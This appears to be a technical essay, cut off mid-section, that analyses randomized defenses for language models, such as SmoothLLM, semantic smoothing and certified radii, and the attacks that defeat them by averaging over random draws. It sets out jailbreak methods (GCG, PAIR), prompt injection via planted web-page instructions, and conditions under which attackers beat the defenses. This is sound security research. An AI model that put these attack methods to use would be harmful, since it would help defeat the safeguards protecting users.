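# Secret randomness in defenses for language models

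## Randomized defenses and what they keep secret

A randomized defense is one whose behavior depends on both the input and a random choice by the defender. For large language models, such defenses mostly alter the text before it reaches the model. SmoothLLM changes random characters in several copies of a prompt and follows the majority of the model's answers. According to *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), the draw of those altered copies is its only randomness. Another defense, Polymorphic Prompt Assembling, randomly picks the pair of strings that marks where untrusted text begins and ends. Operating systems have long used the same idea, placing programs at random memory addresses so that attackers cannot rely on known ones. In each case, the defender hopes that attackers who cannot predict the random choice cannot prepare for it.

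The attacks at issue are jailbreaks and prompt injections. In a jailbreak, as *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) uses the term, the user works against the intent of the model's designer, usually to get harmful content. In a prompt injection, an outsider works against the user, for example by planting instructions in a web page so that an AI agent reading it sends private data away. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, attributes this weakness to language models receiving data and instructions through the same channel. The nonprofit OWASP put prompt injection first in its August 2026 list of risks from language models, for the third year running. However, Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) notes that there are still fairly few recorded incidents.

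NIST also sorts attackers by what they control. Some have query access, meaning they can send prompts and see the answers. Others have resource control, meaning they can alter a document or page that the model will later read. The difference is important for a randomized defense because an attacker with query access gets feedback and can try again, while one with resource control may plant a text and never learn whether it worked.

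Assumptions of this sort make up a threat model. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, divide it into the adversary's goals, capabilities and knowledge, and argue that without a threat model, the claim that a defense works is either unfalsifiable or trivially false. They were writing about adversarial examples, which are inputs (typically images) altered to make a classifier err. Much of the theory of randomized defenses comes from that field. When a defense relies on a secret random draw, the adversary's knowledge is the part of the threat model that matters most.

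### Four things an attacker might know

We can write the defended system as f(x; r), where x is the input, which the attacker controls at least in part, and r is the draw, the random value that the defense uses on this occasion. The distribution is the rule for choosing draws. *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) uses nearly the same notation for image classifiers, with a prediction h(x′, R) and a random R. In software, r usually comes from a pseudorandom generator, an algorithm that turns a starting value, the seed, into numbers that look random. The defender may take a fresh draw for each request or reuse one draw for many.

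Once r is fixed, f is an ordinary deterministic function. *Distributional Adversarial Loss* uses this to ensure that the same input always gets the same label in critical decisions. The method, which the paper calls derandomization, samples several values of R once, keeps them, and always returns the majority vote. In security, derandomization means that an attacker learns or guesses r, after which the randomized defense works no better than a fixed one.

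An attacker might know up to four things about such a system:

- that a defense exists at all;
- the distribution, for example the full list of markers and how often the defense uses each;
- the seed;
- the current draw.

The order is not strict. Someone who knows the seed, the generator and how far it has run can compute every future draw. Someone who learns only the current draw can't use it to predict the next one if the defender draws independently for each request.

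*AlcaTRAz* (Reš, Kaška and colleagues, 2026) presents a defense that rewrites each prompt before the model reads it, inserting punctuation at positions selected by a small tree of rules, which was found by evolutionary search. The paper distinguishes three levels of attacker. A defense-unaware attacker writes jailbreaks for the undefended model. A defense-aware attacker knows that some prompt-level defense is running, but not which rule it applies. A rule-aware attacker knows the rule and can optimize against the whole pipeline. The experiments test only the defense-unaware attacker, across 33 models and 22 types of jailbreak. Average compliance with harmful requests fell from 6.65 to 4.48 on a scale from 0 to 10. *AlcaTRAz* claims no robustness against an attacker who knows the rule.

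AlcaTRAz is a useful example partly because it is not a randomized defense. It rewrites deterministically, using one rule for every request and all 33 models. In the notation above, r is a constant, and anyone who obtains it can use it until the defender evolves another. The paper prints a diagram of the learned tree, so an operator who deployed that tree unchanged would have to account from the first day for attackers who know the rule.

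Work on randomized defenses tends to assume that the attacker knows how the defense works but not which random values it will draw. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) studies image defenses in what it calls the white-box setting, where the adversary has the network, its weights and the defense, and knows the distribution of the randomness but not its value at test time. *To Protect the LLM Agent Against the Prompt Injection Attack* (2025), which presents Polymorphic Prompt Assembling, likewise assumes that the attacker knows the assembly strategy and the complete list of markers, but not which are picked for each request.

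### Kerckhoffs' principle and what counts as a secret

This division between public design and secret value comes from cryptography. In 1883 the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs published six rules for military ciphers. The second rule is that the system must not need secrecy, so that the enemy could steal it without causing trouble. The third is that keys must be easy to change. In the modern reading, which Petitcolas (2023) gives in *Kerckhoffs' Principle*, security must depend only on the choice of keys, and designers should treat everything else, including the algorithm, as public knowledge. Claude Shannon put this as "the enemy knows the system." Petitcolas also draws the more general lesson that any secret is a potential source of failure, so a system should have few secrets and be able to replace them easily.

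Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder applied the rule to computers in 1975, in a paper that Levchenko reprints in *Principles* (2017) for a course on computer security. They argued that reviewers can examine an open design without endangering it, and that nobody can realistically keep a widely distributed system secret. They also noted that some people, especially those used to military security, agreed that a mechanism should not depend on ignorance but would still hide the design, because hiding it makes an attack harder and more likely to be detected. That seems a fair reason not to publish a chatbot's exact configuration, but it doesn't justify testing the defense only against people who have never heard of it. Nasr and colleagues tested 12 published defenses with attackers who adapted to each design. The attackers got past most of the defenses more than 90% of the time, although the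 original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for the majority.

In a randomized defense, the existence of the defense and its distribution count as public, while the seed and the draw count as secret. Carlini and colleagues set two conditions for a good secret. It must be easy to replace, meaning that an efficient procedure exists for generating a new one if the old one gets out. It must also be nonextractable, meaning that an adversary who can query the system should learn nothing about it.

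They accept randomness that the defense chooses fresh for each input, as long as its distribution is public, but they reject a single random vector that the defense adds to every output of a classifier. Suppose the undefended network scores an image at 0.70 and 0.30 for two classes, and the defended one returns 0.75 and 0.25. Subtracting the first scores from the second gives the vector (0.05, −0.05), which is the same for every other image. The vector meets the first condition because generating a new one takes no time, but it fails the second because a single query reveals it.

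AlcaTRAz has trouble meeting the first condition. Its search ran for 105 generations, each with 50 candidate trees and 230 training prompts. By the researchers' count of calls per generation, that comes to about 1.2 million calls to the target model and as many to the model that scores the answers. A shorter search might be enough, but they did not study how the result depends on its length. They also did not test whether queries would reveal the rule, so that remains an open question.

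Information theory gives an exact meaning to the claim that an attacker learns nothing. *Active Inference as Context Acquisition for AI Agents* (2026) models the attacker as having prior beliefs about hidden features of a defense, choosing a query, seeing a signal and updating by Bayes' rule. The attacker's gain over a conversation is the mutual information between the hidden features and the signals, which is the average reduction in uncertainty about the features from seeing the signals. A secret is nonextractable when this quantity is zero for every strategy the attacker has the resources to carry out. The paper works out one case where part of the mutual information is zero. If a system draws its refusals from a fixed distribution unrelated to the hidden features, and there are no side channels, the content of a refusal carries no information about those features, although the fact that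 the system refused still might.

### The matching game

Even a good secret helps the defender only if the moves come in the right order. A game with two choices on each side illustrates this. The defender picks A or B at random, and the attacker prepares an input that works against A or one that works against B.

| | Attacker prepares for A | Attacker prepares for B |
|---|---|---|
| Defender draws A | Attack succeeds | Attack fails |
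| Defender draws B | Attack fails | Attack succeeds |

If the defender always plays A, an attacker who knows the design always wins. If the defender flips a fair coin to decide whether to play A, and does so after the attacker has committed to an input, the attacker wins half the time, whatever the input. If the attacker sees the result before choosing an input, the attacker always wins, so the flip doesn't help the defender.

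In general, let S(x, r) be 1 if input x succeeds on draw r and 0 if it fails. An attacker who knows the distribution but must commit first can achieve at best

max over x of the average over r of S(x, r).

An attacker who sees the draw first achieves

the average over r of the maximum over x of S(x, r).

The second number is never smaller than the first. In the game above, the larger is 1 and the smaller is 1/2. The difference between them is the most that hiding the draw can help against a single attempt, so secrecy doesn't help when the two are equal.

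*Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues, 2021) gives a version with actual classifiers. Half of the data, with label −1, sits at the point 0 on a line. The other half, with label +1, is split equally between −1 and +1. The attacker may move each point by at most 1. If the defender uses either of two simple classifiers alone, the attacker can force an error on every point, a risk of 1. If the defender flips a coin between the two, the risk drops to 3/4. The drop comes entirely from the points at 0. The attacker must move them left to fool one classifier or right to fool the other, and it guesses wrong half the time. The coin flip does not protect the points at −1 and +1, because moving them to 0 fools both classifiers.

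An earlier paper, *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* (2020), showed that under certain conditions a random mixture of classifiers can do better in the worst case than any deterministic classifier. Meunier and colleagues let the attacker randomize too, and proved that the defender's best guaranteed risk is then the same whichever side has to announce its strategy first. Announcing a strategy here means revealing the probability distribution, but not the particular choice drawn from it. A defender with the best distribution therefore loses nothing by publishing it, which is consistent with Kerckhoffs' principle, but the result gives no such assurance for a badly chosen distribution.

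The title *The Attacker Moves Second* fits this picture if we add a third move. The defender settles on a design, the attacker studies it and picks an input, and then the defense draws r. An instruction in a planted web page is written before the draw if the agent picks its marker when it reads the page. A chat user also commits to an input before each new draw, but sees the answer and can try again.

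### Six premises

A designer who relies on a secret draw is therefore relying on several separate claims, and evidence for one need not support the others.

1. **The attacker commits before the draw.** A draw that the defender keeps for a whole day comes before nearly every input of that day, and secrecy then has to do the work that timing would have done.
2. **No single input succeeds on most draws.** If one does, the attacker has no need to know r.
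3. **The draw is hard to guess.** What counts is the probability of the likeliest value, since a sensible attacker guesses that one first. Nasr and colleagues warn against confusing cryptographic hardness with a problem that costs a few days of computing on rented chips.
4. **The draw does not leak.** Neither the model's answers nor any other observable behavior of the system gives it away.
5. **Nobody can recompute the draw from the seed.** A value that never appears in any output is still no secret if the attacker can obtain or guess the seed and run the same generator.
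6. **Repeated tries do not add up to success.** In the matching game with a fresh coin each time, ten attempts succeed at least once with probability 1 − (1/2)^10, or about 99.9%.

The other premises concern how the defender makes, uses and guards the secret, and ordinary security engineering can help a good deal with all of that. The second premise concerns whether a single input works across most draws, which depends on how the model responds to altered text. A longer or better-guarded secret doesn't change this if the extra draws all leave the attack intact. In the example of Meunier and colleagues, the same attack already works on half of the data however the coin lands, even though the coin is perfectly fair and perfectly hidden.

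## Defenses that perturb the prompt at random

Perturbation defenses depend most on the second premise. They change the prompt at random because an attack that works on the original text may fail on most altered versions. SmoothLLM, the best known of them, has a formula for how often the defense should succeed, which makes it fairly easy to see where the secret draw matters.

### SmoothLLM step by step

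Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *SmoothLLM*, took the idea from randomized smoothing, a technique that adds noise to many copies of an image and goes with the label a classifier gives most often. For a language model, the procedure runs as follows:

1. Make N copies of the prompt.
2. In each copy, independently change q percent of the characters.
3. Send every copy to the model and collect the N answers.
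4. Have a judge function mark each answer 1 if it counts as a jailbreak and 0 if it doesn't.
5. Take a majority vote over the marks, and return one of the answers that agree with the result.

There are three kinds of change. A swap replaces characters at random positions with random ones, an insertion adds random characters, and a patch overwrites a run of consecutive characters. The changes can fall anywhere in the prompt because the defender doesn't know which part, if any, is the attack. The draw r consists of the positions and new characters for all N copies.

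In step 5, the copies in effect vote on whether to answer or refuse, and a tie counts as a refusal. The judge in the main experiments only checks for stock refusal phrases, so a helpful answer to a harmless question also gets a 1. This is why the defense returns an answer when the vote is for "jailbreak", even though that answer may be jailbroken.

Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a jailbreak from 2023, searches for a string of characters, usually gibberish, to append to a harmful request. It succeeded on 98% of requests against the open model Vicuna and on about half against Llama 2. The defense grew out of Robey and colleagues' finding that these suffixes were fragile. Random changes to the suffix cut the success rate by at least half at nearly every setting they tried, and for some kinds of change, altering 10% of its characters brought the rate below 1%. The full defense, with swaps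 and more than six copies, also kept the success rate below 1% on both models.

The defense worked less well against attacks written in ordinary language. In PAIR, one language model keeps rewriting a request until another complies. The defense lowered PAIR's success rate from 82% to 47% against Vicuna and from 50% to 25% against GPT-4.

The defense also has drawbacks for ordinary users, since each request takes N calls to the model and the altered text is harder to read. On PIQA, a benchmark of everyday physical reasoning, Llama 2 scored 76.7% undefended. With 20 copies and 5% of characters changed, it scored 70.3% for patches and 64.3% for swaps.

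### Characters, tokens or meaning

*Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (Ji, Hou and colleagues, 2024) presents SemanticSmooth, which keeps the copies and the vote but replaces the typos with rewrites meant to preserve meaning. The seven kinds of rewrite are correcting the spelling, putting verbs in the past tense, substituting synonyms, translating, summarizing, paraphrasing and reformatting. The language model does the rewriting, and because it samples its words at random, the same instruction gives a different text each time.

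The best rewrite depends on the attack. Correcting the spelling tends to destroy a gibberish suffix but barely changes a fluent PAIR prompt. Summarizing may remove the fictional story that such a prompt uses as cover. Ji and colleagues therefore train a small network that reads the prompt and assigns a probability to each of the seven rewrites. They reward the network when the language model refuses attacks and when it answers harmless questions correctly. The randomness then comes from the choice of rewrite and the model's own sampling.

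A third family of defenses works on tokens, the words or pieces of words that a model reads. With some fixed probability, it replaces each token with a placeholder or a random other token. This is cruder than paraphrasing, but the probabilities of the possible results are easy to write down, unlike those of a paraphrase. The strongest mathematical guarantees depend on knowing these probabilities.

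Lin, Niu and colleagues (2026) combine the approaches in *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing*. Their defense randomly damages characters or words in each copy of the prompt, repairs the copy with one of the SemanticSmooth rewrites, then queries the model and takes the vote. If the vote is to answer, the model answers the original prompt; otherwise, the defense returns one of the refusals. The damage is local but the repair works on the whole prompt, so the two don't simply cancel out.

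The table gives their results for Vicuna. The three middle columns are attack success rates, where lower is better, and the last column is accuracy on a benchmark of harmless instructions. AutoDAN-Turbo is an automated attack that combines several jailbreak strategies. SemanticSmooth and Disrupt-and-Rectify both use a trained network to choose the rewrites.

| Defense | GCG | PAIR | AutoDAN-Turbo | Harmless instructions |
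|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.2% | 98% | 80% | 38.1% |
| SmoothLLM | 8.6% | 52% | 52% | 19.8% |
| SemanticSmooth | 2.2% | 22% | 44% | 35.4% |
| Disrupt-and-Rectify | 0% | 20% | 38% | 36.7% |

Disrupt-and-Rectify does best of the three defenses in every column, although the undefended model scores slightly higher on harmless instructions. Most of its advantage over SmoothLLM on those instructions seems to come from the rewriting, since SemanticSmooth has nearly the same advantage. Against defended GPT-3.5, AutoDAN-Turbo succeeded 31% of the time, compared with 64% undefended. When Lin and colleagues ran PAIR directly against the defended models, instead of reusing prompts it had found on undefended ones, its success rate on Vicuna rose only from 20% to 22%. But PAIR doesn't use the defense's distribution, and attacks that do are a harder test. The models are also several generations old.

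The kind of change matters about as much as the amount. In a separate test with 10 copies and 10% of the prompt disrupted, GCG succeeded 3% of the time against character swaps and 17% against word substitutions, while PAIR succeeded 72% of the time against character swaps and 50% against word substitutions. No single kind of change was best against both attacks, so Disrupt-and-Rectify mixes character and word changes at random.

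### The arithmetic of the vote

Let α be the probability that one randomly altered copy breaks the attack, meaning that the model refuses that copy. The draws for different copies are independent, so the number of copies that break the attack follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in N flips of a biased coin. The vote comes out as a refusal if at least half of them do:

P(defense succeeds) = sum over t from ⌈N/2⌉ to N of C(N, t) α^t (1 − α)^(N − t).

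Here C(N, t) is the number of ways to choose t copies out of N. With N = 10 and α = 0.8, the terms for t = 5 to t = 10 are about 0.026, 0.088, 0.201, 0.302, 0.268 and 0.107, which add up to 99.4%. A single altered copy would stop the attack only 80% of the time. The rule about ties also adds a few percentage points, since the figure would be 96.7% if the defense needed six refusals out of ten.

Smoothing follows the majority of random draws, so it does worse than a single random change against an input that survives most draws. As a numerical example of the second premise, suppose α is 0.3. A single copy then stops the attack 30% of the time, but a vote over ten copies stops it only 15% of the time, and adding more copies lowers the rate further.

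Lin and colleagues replace the exact sum with Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound on how far an average of independent trials strays from its expected value. To succeed with probability at least 1 − δ, it is enough that

α ≥ 1/2 + √(ln(1/δ) / (2N)).

For small N, the bound requires a much higher α than necessary, although they call it tight. With ten copies and a target of 99%, it requires α of about 0.98, while the exact formula shows that about 0.78 is enough. The bound is mainly useful for showing how the required α falls toward one half as N grows.

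### How easily an attack breaks

All of this takes α as given. To calculate it, Robey and colleagues assume that the attack's suffix is k-unstable, meaning that it fails if at least k of its characters differ from the original and works otherwise. Then α is the probability that the random changes alter at least k characters of the suffix.

For swaps this is a counting problem. Suppose the prompt has m characters, of which m_S belong to the suffix, and the defense picks M positions. The probability that exactly i of them fall in the suffix is

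C(m_S, i) · C(m − m_S, M − i) / C(m, M).

Adding this up for all i from k upward gives α, apart from a small correction for swaps that happen to pick the character already there. (The formula in *SmoothLLM* has C(M, i) where C(m_S, i) should stand.)

The result depends heavily on k. Take a prompt of 168 characters with a 96-character suffix, which is about the average for the attacks on Llama 2, and let the defense swap 5% of the characters, or 8 positions. With an alphabet of 100 characters:

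- if two changes break the attack, α is about 0.99, and ten copies are practically certain to stop it;
- if it takes five, α is about 0.51, and the vote succeeds about 66% of the time;
- if it takes eight, α is below 0.01, and the vote almost never succeeds.

A defender can choose q and N, but k is a property of the attack and the model. Attacks also probably don't have a sharp k. Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, changed increasing numbers of characters in jailbreaks of Llama 2 and Vicuna and found that the success rate fell gradually and never quite reached zero. For GCG suffixes on Llama 2 with swaps, the success rate after k changes was roughly 0.292 e^(−0.376k) + 0.013. The rate for PAIR prompts fell more slowly and leveled off higher, since a few typos rarely change what a sentence means.

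They therefore relax the assumption. A suffix is (k, ε)-unstable if, given that at least k of its characters change, the attack still works with probability at most ε. Setting ε to 0 removes the exceptions. The new guarantee simply multiplies by the chance of failure:

α ≥ (1 − ε) · P(at least k changes fall in the suffix).

Kumarappan and Mehrotra work through a case in which an organization wants to stop GCG attacks on Llama 2 at least 95% of the time and accepts ε = 0.05. The fitted curve drops below 0.05 at k = 6. For a prompt of 240 characters with a 100-character suffix and 10% of characters swapped, the probability of at least six changes in the suffix is about 0.98, so α is at least 0.93. They recommend ten copies, but by their formula two would be enough, because a tie counts as a refusal and the attack would succeed only if both copies failed.

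That is a little suspicious, because the definition concerns a single suffix, while the fitted curve averages over hundreds of them. An average of 5% could mean that every suffix survives one change in twenty, in which case voting works very well, or that one suffix in twenty survives nearly every change, in which case no number of copies will stop that suffix. An attacker would look for suffixes of the second kind. The experiments also cover only two models of 7 billion parameters, and the curve must be refitted for each combination of model, attack and type of change.

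### Certificates for every nearby prompt

Another kind of guarantee, the certified radius, does not depend on how the attacker searches for changes. It is a number d such that making up to d changes to the input cannot alter the decision. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) calculates such radii for safety detectors, which are language models instructed to say whether a prompt is harmful. The defense feeds the detector many noisy copies of the prompt and flags the prompt if the average score exceeds a threshold.

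The argument is simplest for masking. Suppose the noise hides each token with probability β, and the attacker has substituted d tokens of a harmful prompt. With probability β^d, the noise hides all d of them, and then the noisy copy is exactly what the original prompt would have given. In every other case, assume the worst, that the detector scores the copy as harmless. If the original prompt has an average score of p, the altered one must still score at least

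p − (1 − β^d).

The guarantee shrinks quickly with each substitution. With β = 0.25 and p close to 1, it is 0.25 after one substitution and about 0.00006 after seven. An ordinary threshold of one half therefore wouldn't certify even one substitution. Chen and colleagues instead use a threshold of 0.000046, which they calibrated on harmless prompts, and can certify up to seven.

Their two headline figures come from different settings, both using random replacement of tokens, a threshold of 0.000046 and a million noisy copies for each of 50 harmful requests:

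- **2.02 tokens** is the average radius for a GPT-4o detector when the attacker may substitute tokens anywhere in the prompt, with β = 0.1.
- **6.41 tokens** is the average for a Llama 3 8B detector in a suffix setting, with β = 0.25. Here the defense leaves the first ten tokens alone, adds 20 repetitions of a padding string at the end, and applies noise to everything after the fixed beginning. The radius counts substitutions within that noisy region.

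The figure of 2.02 is small, but it may be near the largest value that makes sense. By the researchers' own annotation, an attacker could change an average of only 2.12 tokens before it became possible to remove the harmful meaning, at which point a good detector should change its classification. The radius of 6.41 is well short of the 20-token suffixes in the same researchers' attack experiments. Neither figure covers insertions or deletions, and both apply to the detector's classification, not the safety of what a chatbot then writes.

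The low threshold is the main weakness. When Chen and colleagues raised it to 0.1 or 0.5 in a sample of their settings, the average radius fell to zero. If the detector gives only yes-or-no answers, a system would also need tens of thousands of model calls per request to notice a score at the threshold, which corresponds to one "harmful" verdict in about 22,000 copies. Such numbers are normal for this kind of certificate. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) gives a range of tens to hundreds of thousands of noisy samples per input, and *CluCERT* (2025) also describes large-scale certification with language models as computationally demanding.

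Much larger radii warrant caution. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (Cheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports an average radius of 14.6 tokens for a majority vote over copies that each keep 70% of the prompt's tokens, but its proof doesn't support this. A single changed token appears in 70% of the copies, and in the worst case the proof allows for, all of those copies flip and the defense loses the vote.

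### What has to stay secret

All of these guarantees hold even if the attacker knows the defense. In the binomial formula, α depends on the prompt and on the distribution of changes. An attacker who knows N, q, the alphabet and the model can search for a prompt with a low α, as attacks that average over the randomness do. But once the attacker has chosen a prompt, the formula gives the right probability for it. The certificates are stronger because they cover every prompt within the radius, including the best one that a fully informed attacker could find.

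The guarantees do require the prompt to be independent of the random draws. Kumarappan and Mehrotra state this in their threat model, where the attacker has no access to the random seeds and can't adapt the suffix to the altered copies within a single run. A defender can meet the condition by choosing the changes after the prompt arrives, from a source that the attacker can't predict. *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards* (2023) shows that tampering with the source of randomness can defeat smoothing for image classifiers.

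The 99.4% in the earlier example is an average over random draws. If the attacker knows the draws in advance, that average no longer applies, because any given prompt either works or fails on those draws. The attacker can test prompts in private and submit only one that works. If each candidate has α = 0.8 and independently beats the known draws with probability 0.6%, the search takes about 157 candidates on average, and the defender sees only one request. Without the draws, the attacker would have to make those attempts on the live system, where someone might notice. Even so, *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) argues that repeated attempts can make a randomized defense less secure than a deterministic one.

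The certificates fail in the same way. A certified radius applies to the average score over all possible draws, which a running system can only estimate from a sample. The estimate is usually close if the sample is independent of the prompt, but it can be far from the average if the attacker has chosen the prompt to suit that sample. In that case, the radius doesn't guarantee anything about the system's actual decision.

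Even partial knowledge of the random changes greatly weakens the defense. Suppose the attacker knows the changes to five of the ten copies and finds a prompt that succeeds on all five, while α remains 0.8 for the rest. The defense then works only if all five of the other copies break the attack, which happens with probability 0.8^5, or about 33%.

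## Attacks that average over the randomness

Researchers can test the second premise, that no single input succeeds on most draws, by searching for one that does. The standard method is expectation over transformation (EOT), which was originally developed for a problem that didn't involve a defender.

Adversarial images often stop working when someone prints and photographs them, because the angle, distance and lighting change what the classifier receives. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, treated these conditions as random draws outside the attacker's control. They searched for objects that would fool the classifier on average over all of them. In the notation of the matching game, the search looks for the x that maximizes

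average over r of L(x, r).

Here L is a score that rises as the model gets closer to the output the attacker wants. It replaces S(x, r), which is always 0 or 1 and so can't show whether a failed input came close.

The exact average is usually too expensive to compute, so the search estimates it with a sample mean. At each step it takes n draws and computes

(L(x, r₁) + … + L(x, rₙ)) / n.

The attack also averages the gradients, which show how to change x to raise the score. Taking new draws at every step keeps x from overfitting to one set.

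Attacks that average over the randomness don't use the draw that the defender will make later. The attacker samples from the distribution, which is assumed to be public under Kerckhoffs' principle. To score inputs, the attacker needs either a private copy of the model or query access. With query access, the attacker doesn't need to know the distribution, because the defended system makes the draws.

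Athalye and colleagues altered 1,000 images this way and tested each on 1,000 new random transformations. On average, the classifier gave the attacker's chosen label 96.4% of the time. They also 3D-printed a turtle with an altered surface pattern. In 100 photographs from many viewpoints, the classifier labeled it a rifle 82 times, some other wrong object 16 times and a turtle twice. The attack worked even though they had only an approximate model of the printer, the lighting and the camera, so an attacker doesn't need to know the distribution exactly.

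They also found that an attacker generally has to change the image more for the attack to work across a wider range of transformations. A defender can therefore make the attack harder by using larger random changes, but these also make the system worse for ordinary users, as SmoothLLM's typos do.

### How many draws an attacker needs

A small example shows how the sampling error falls. Suppose input A succeeds on 60% of draws and input B on 50%. The attacker tries each on n separate draws and keeps whichever succeeded more often, choosing at random if they tie. The difference between the two observed rates has a standard error of

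√(0.6 × 0.4/n + 0.5 × 0.5/n) = 0.7/√n.

| Draws per input | Standard error of the difference | Chance of keeping the worse input |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 45% |
| 10 | 0.22 | 33% |
| 100 | 0.07 | 8% |
| 400 | 0.035 | 0.2% |

An attacker who compares versions of an attack using one random draw each is nearly guessing which is better. Quadrupling the number of draws halves the error, so a moderate number of draws can reveal even small improvements. A defense with a trillion equally likely possible draws is no harder to average over than one with a thousand, provided that the results vary by the same amount.

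Tests with too few draws can make a defense look better than it is. *DRIFT* (2025), which presents a randomized image defense, measured accuracy under attacks that averaged 5, 10 or 20 draws per step. Going from 5 to 20 draws lowered accuracy by about 6 percentage points when the attacker could make only tiny changes to the image, and by about 19 points when larger changes were allowed. At the largest limit on changes, going from 10 to 20 draws lowered accuracy by 6 points, so 20 draws were probably still too few.

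Searching for a single success is also a mistake, because that success may be luck. If 100 inputs each succeed on 10% of draws, about ten will succeed on the first try, but each of those ten will still fail on about 90% of later draws. *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* (2022) therefore advises attackers of randomized classifiers to maximize the expected loss instead of looking for inputs that the model misclassifies once. It found that AutoAttack, a standard suite of attacks designed for deterministic defenses, was ineffective against random transformations.

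An attacker who only has query access and averages M draws per score can take only 1/M as many steps with the same number of queries. *Understanding the Robustness of Randomized Feature Defense Against Query-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2023) tested this trade-off with M set to 5 and 10. Averaging weakened the randomized defenses even when the total number of queries stayed the same.

### Randomized image defenses under attack

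Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defenses from a 2018 machine learning conference, all presented as resistant to attackers who knew the network and the defense. Seven relied on what they called obfuscated gradients, which deprive the attacker of a usable gradient without necessarily removing the adversarial examples. A gradient can be missing or wrong because a step of the defense isn't differentiable, it can vanish or explode in a very deep computation, or it can be stochastic, changing direction with each random draw. Their attacks defeated six of the seven completely and the other partially.

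One of the six defenses randomly resized each image and randomly padded it with zeros, with 12,528 possible combinations of size and position. Its designers had tested an attack on a small, fixed set of combinations, which left the classifier with 32.8% accuracy, and they dismissed a larger attack as "computationally impossible." EOT, which doesn't need to go through every combination, reduced the accuracy to 0%, even when Athalye, Carlini and Wagner counted an attack as successful only if the same image fooled the classifier on all ten random draws. An image that worked on half of all draws would pass that test about once in a thousand times, so these images must have worked on nearly all of them. The earlier attack had failed because it overfitted to its fixed set of combinations.

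Another defense randomly dropped pixels or replaced patches of the image. Its designers had called the attacker's lack of access to the test-time randomness "particularly crucial." The new attack reduced the accuracy to 0% without that access.

Designers of later defenses tested them against adaptive attacks, but often poor ones. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues reexamined 13 published defenses and substantially lowered the accuracy of every one. One of these, mixup inference, blends the input with randomly chosen images from other classes and averages the classifier's outputs over 15 such blends. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, the classifier alone was 42.5% accurate under attack. The designers reported that adding the defense raised this to 63.4% against an attacker unaware of it and about 57% against an adaptive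 one.

The designers' code showed that their adaptive attack ran several ordinary attacks and averaged the finished images, which rarely works when the individual attacks fail. Tramèr and colleagues included the blending in their attack, with new random images at every step, and accuracy fell to 43.9%, almost exactly the classifier's accuracy without the defense. They say they didn't need EOT, probably because each pass through the defense already averaged over several blends.

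The ME-Net defense discards random pixels and reconstructs the image. An attack that averaged over 40 random masks per step cut ME-Net's accuracy from 35% to 15%. Most of that 15% seems to come from the classifier, which kept about 10% accuracy when attacked without the random preprocessing.

Some randomized defenses have held up better. The 2022 study of random transformations found no real robustness on Imagenette, a ten-class set of larger photographs, but substantial robustness on CIFAR-10. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) found that attacks prepared under different random settings changed the image in very different ways, with an average correlation of only 0.08 between the changes. EOT didn't overcome this well. It was more like an attack built for one draw and tried on another than like an attack that follows the true gradient. Hiding the draw may therefore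 make a real difference here. But a low correlation between the attacks that a search happened to find doesn't rule out a single attack that works on most draws.

### Evaluating the averaged classifier

Sampling error can also make a defense look worse than it is. Hill, Mitchell and Zhu (2020), in *Stochastic Security*, studied a defense that applies about 1,500 small random updates to an image before classifying it. The updates are meant to remove adversarial changes. They found many images whose predicted label varied when the defense averaged about 10 runs but was consistently correct with about 150. An evaluator who averaged 10 runs could count a chance error as a successful attack.

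They propose that both sides should work with the averaged classifier,

F(x) = average over r of f(x; r),

where f gives the scores for each class. F is deterministic, although each estimate of it uses random draws. A defender should approximate F with enough draws to make the answer stable, and an evaluator should declare an attack successful only if it changes the answer of F. EOT is then simply the ordinary gradient attack on F.

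On CIFAR-10, the defense classified 84% of unaltered images correctly. Its accuracy was 79% against attacks prepared for the classifier alone, and 55% against an adaptive attack that combined EOT with an approximation for the parts that are hard to differentiate. According to the paper, ME-Net's accuracy was 15% under the same kind of attack.

Secrecy adds little protection under this approach. As the defender averages more runs, the answer depends less on the particular draws. In the limit, an attacker who knew every draw would gain nothing, so any remaining robustness must come from the second premise. SmoothLLM with ten copies is far from that limit.

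### The same attacks on language models

Averaging is harder in text. Robey and colleagues proved that SmoothLLM isn't a differentiable function of its input and concluded that GCG, which relies on gradients, can't attack it adaptively. They instead built a substitute that replaces random tokens rather than characters, because changing characters can change the number of tokens in the prompt, and then the gradients from different copies don't line up. They searched for suffixes that did well on average over the substitute's copies and tried them on SmoothLLM. With ten copies, these suffixes were no stronger than ones prepared for an undefended model.

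Tramèr and colleagues consider that kind of result a red flag, because an attack that takes the defense into account should almost always do substantially better than one that ignores it. The most likely explanation is that the attack averaged over the wrong distribution. Altering one character can split a word into several unfamiliar tokens, which is different from exchanging one token for another. The substitute also changed only the suffix, whereas SmoothLLM changes the whole prompt. The experiment shows that this attack failed, but it is weak evidence about whether a better one would.

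Attacks can also work well without gradients. Chen and colleagues built a stronger version of GCG that searches without gradients and scores each candidate on the whole defended system. They tested its components on Llama 3 with a filter for improbable text. With the same limit on search steps, the attack succeeded 88% of the time, compared with 43% when it used gradients to pick candidates and 8% when it ignored the filter and attacked only the model.

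They then ran the full attack on 50 harmful requests. The table gives the share that each system still refused.

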